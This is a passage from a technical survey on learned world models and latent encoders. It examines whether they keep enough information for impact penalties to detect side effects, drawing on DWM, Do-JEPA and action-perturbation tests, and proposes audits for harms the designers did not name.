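The proof also needs longer paths than Lamb and colleagues thought. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, describe an environment with four states and $D = 3$ in which training on paths of up to three steps merges two states, although the agent can choose which of the two it will be in four steps later. They show that paths of up to $2D^2 + D$ steps, or 210 for $D = 10$, are always enough unless the environment is periodic, and that some environments need this many up to a constant factor. In periodic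 environments, there may be no sufficient length, and the encoder also has to be trained to predict its next latent state. Their corrected guarantee still assumes that the agent can reach every controllable state from every other.

Toso and colleagues set a stronger requirement, that their inverse model reconstruct every action in a sequence of $H$ steps from the first and last latent states. They proved that, for linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, an encoder that allows exact reconstruction must keep every direction of change that the agent can produce within $H$ steps. This fixes a problem with ordinary latent prediction, which they had proved can drop every unstable part of the motion.

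Exact reconstruction, however, requires a latent state with at least as many numbers as the whole action sequence, which is 35 for a seven-jointed arm over five steps. Toso and colleagues therefore use the loss to push the encoder toward reconstruction without expecting it to reach zero, so the proof does not cover their trained encoders. In a simulated walking task, planning with their model moved a two-legged robot 9.15 meters on average, compared with 0.66 meters for the better of two models trained without action reconstruction and 14.43 meters for the true simulator. This is strong evidence that the encoder kept what walking requires, but the task contained nothing to damage, so it did not test whether the encoder keeps information about harms.

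Toso and colleagues also proved that, as the sequence length $H$ grows, unstable motion comes to dominate the changes that actions can produce. With longer sequences, the representation would therefore be more likely to keep information about a spreading fire. The theorem does not cover changes that neither grow nor fade, such as a broken vase.

### Separating an action's effect from what would have happened anyway

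An impact penalty also needs to know what would have happened without the action. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, divide each change in the latent state $z$ accordingly:

$$\Delta z^{\text{world}} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{t+1} \mid \text{history},\, a_t = \varnothing\big] - z_t, \qquad \Delta z^{\text{action}} = (z_{t+1} - z_t) - \Delta z^{\text{world}}.$$

Substituting the first expression into the second gives $z_{t+1}$ minus its expected value under the no-op, which is the deviation from the stepwise inaction baseline in latent space.

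During training, DWM adds an extra output, called the world head, to the model. Training swaps actions between examples and requires this output to stay the same for the same history and to differ between histories. Another term keeps the output's direction separate from that of the remainder, which represents the action's effect. After training, the designer discards the world head and plans with the original model.

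Zhang and colleagues tested DWM on tasks where things move by themselves.

| Task | Motion without any action | Planning success, LeWM | Planning success, LeWM with DWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T with gravity | the block slides | 32% | 44% |
| Reacher with gravity | the arm falls | 60% | 70.7% |
| TwoRoom with drift | the agent drifts | 60% | 76.7% |
| Ball-in-Cup | the ball swings on a string | 36.8% | 42.8% |

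Adding examples of inaction (no-ops) to the training data did not improve ordinary LeWM's performance on Push-T with gravity. When no-ops made up 30% of the data, it succeeded 30% of the time. So a designer cannot assume that recording plenty of no-ops will produce a model that separates the agent's effects from the background.

A penalty cannot yet use the world head as its baseline, because training never compares the head's output with what happened after a real no-op. Zhang and colleagues found that the output barely responds to the action, but an output that doesn't depend on the action can still predict inaction poorly. It would be safer to run the main model with the no-op and check its predictions against recorded cases. DWM also divides only the changes that the encoder records, so with the position-only encoder, the passage has the same action effect whether or not a vase stands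 in it.

### Training on pairs of futures

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the complete state of a simulator, run it once with an action and once with a reference action, and train a model to predict the difference between the two latent futures. Both runs share the same starting state and random events, so only the action can cause a difference. They also train a control model on the same runs, but as separate examples that are not compared.

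| Test | Error in predicted effects, compared with control | Error in ordinary predictions, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, pairs like those in training | 28.4% lower | 39.7% lower |
| Push-T, unfiltered expert actions | 11.2% lower | 17.5% lower |
| CausalWorld with changed physics, trained from scratch | about 20% lower | about 51% higher |
| CausalWorld with changed physics, existing model fine-tuned | about 13% lower | about the same |

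In CausalWorld, a simulated task in which a robot finger pushes a block, the reference action was a mirrored movement of the finger, so those results compare one movement with another, not with doing nothing. In Push-T, the reference action was a true no-op.

The improvement on Push-T partly disappeared when Resani and Shi converted latent effects into movements of the block. Among the unfiltered pairs where the block moved, the error was 3% higher than the control's. The block had moved in half of the training pairs but in only 6.5% of the unfiltered ones. When Resani and Shi trained on natural action sequences instead, the physical error fell by 13.5% on new sequences of the same kind. The benefit therefore depends on whether the training pairs resemble what the agent will do.

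Latent distance was also a poor guide to physical distance. In CausalWorld, two latent directions accounted for about 99.8% of the physical error, so a small error in those directions mattered far more than a large error elsewhere in the latent state. A penalty equal to the latent distance between the states that result from acting and from waiting would weight harms in the same arbitrary way.

Pairing does not by itself stop an encoder from representing harmful and harmless outcomes identically. If the encoder gives whole and broken vases the same latent state, breaking a vase adds nothing to the true latent difference or the predicted one, so the loss does not penalize the omission. Pairing improves the model's predictions of effects that the encoder already records.

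### Effects outside the training data

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, test action effects directly. They change an action slightly and compare the resulting change in the model's prediction, $\hat{\Delta}$, with the change in the simulator, $\Delta$:

$$AP = \frac{\lVert \hat{\Delta} - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and a model that predicts no effect scores 1. Gaggar and colleagues retrained only the prediction part of an existing model, using 100,000 interactions from different sources. Models trained on expert demonstrations had similar errors in predicting the state whether or not random noise was added to the actions. But the noise improved predictions of action effects by about 16% in a pushing task and 48% in a peg-insertion task. A model trained only on competent behavior can therefore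 look accurate and still be wrong about what other actions would do, and AUP has to evaluate many such actions.

The score can still hide a small side effect. Suppose a push moves the arm and a block by 1 unit in total and a vase by 0.1. A model that predicts everything except the vase's movement still gets a good score of about 0.1. A designer should compute the score separately for each object.

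Learning about damage also requires data in which damage occurs. A simulator can easily supply examples of broken vases, while a household robot would have to break real ones or learn from recordings. If those recordings don't include the actions, a model has to infer them, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that errors in the inferred actions build up at the edges of the data, where reliable examples matter most.

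Delay causes a similar gap. Training on five-step sequences does not teach an inverse model to keep an early sign of damage that appears after fifty steps, and the test by Gaggar and colleagues covers only the next five steps. Damage outside the sensors' range never enters the training data.

Some features matter even though the agent cannot change them, like the block in the maze. Lamb and colleagues say an encoder should keep obstacles because they affect the agent's control. CF-JEPA assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, and Byrd and colleagues note that a person working beside the robot would break this assumption. An encoder that kept everything an action alters would keep too much, including the air currents behind butterfly effects. Inverse dynamics drops the air currents because the action can be recovered without them, and it can drop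 the vase for the same reason.

### A penalty that changes as the encoder learns

If the encoder keeps learning while the agent trains, the penalty changes even when the encoder loses no information. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) cites a result that, under Gaussian assumptions, a common kind of latent prediction determines the latent state only up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). Suppose breaking a vase moves the latent state from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the auxiliary reward is the first coordinate. If later training rotates the latent space by a quarter turn, breaking the vase moves the state to (0, 1) instead. The breakage then no longer changes the auxiliary reward, although the encoder still separates whole and broken vases perfectly.

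The rotation would not change a penalty based on latent distance, but a change of scale would. Ivashkov and colleagues point out that their encoder can rescale individual dimensions. If it halves the dimension that records the vase, the penalty for breaking the vase also halves, as if the designer had halved $\beta$ for vases alone.

Training the encoder on the penalty would be the most dangerous arrangement. Training could then lower the penalty by moving the latent states for whole and broken vases closer together, without protecting any vases, so the training procedure should prevent the penalty from updating the encoder.

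Freezing the encoder before task training, as the SafeLife experiment did, prevents all of these changes. But a frozen encoder cannot learn to represent objects that the agent first encounters later. If the encoder must keep learning, a designer could keep a fixed set of recorded outcomes, recompute their penalties after each update and reject any update that sharply lowers one. This check protects only against losses that the recorded outcomes reveal. The agent would also have to relearn its auxiliary action values whenever the auxiliary reward changed.

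### Auditing for harms the designers did not choose

An audit that tests the encoder on vases alone shows only whether it preserves information about vases. To test for unnamed harms, the test cases have to come from somewhere other than the designers' list.

In a simulator, a program can choose which variables to change. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied a model of two colliding objects. They changed one object's velocity in the simulator, gave the model the altered observation and checked whether its predictions followed the altered future. An auditor could apply the same procedure to variables drawn at random from everything the simulator tracks. If the encoder merges none of 3,000 random changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that it merges fewer than about 0.1% of changes drawn in the same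 way. This bound doesn't limit how often the encoder merges kinds of change that the program rarely or never draws.

An auditor can also look for physically different outcomes that the agent can cause but the encoder merges. From one saved state, the auditor runs many different action sequences and groups those that end in nearly the same latent state. Any physical difference within a group is one that the agent can cause and the encoder has dropped. For the vase robot with a position-only encoder, the passage and the detour would fall into one group, but the images would show a broken vase in one case and a whole one in the other. People still have to review the differences, because many will be trivial, such as a shifted shadow, but they only have to recognize a harm when they see it, which is much easier than thinking of it beforehand.

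Both methods depend on the simulator, which contains only what its builders included. Outside a simulator, nobody can restore a room to exactly the same state and try a different action. An auditor could instead record the room with sensors that the encoder does not use, and look for pairs of moments when the latent states match but the sensor readings differ. An infrared camera would have revealed the overheated wax, even if the auditor had installed it for another reason.

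The auditor should also compute the penalty for both outcomes in each pair, since an encoder may separate two outcomes that the auxiliary rewards treat alike. Once the designers retrain the encoder on the failures an audit found, those harms have been named, so the next audit needs to test different ones.
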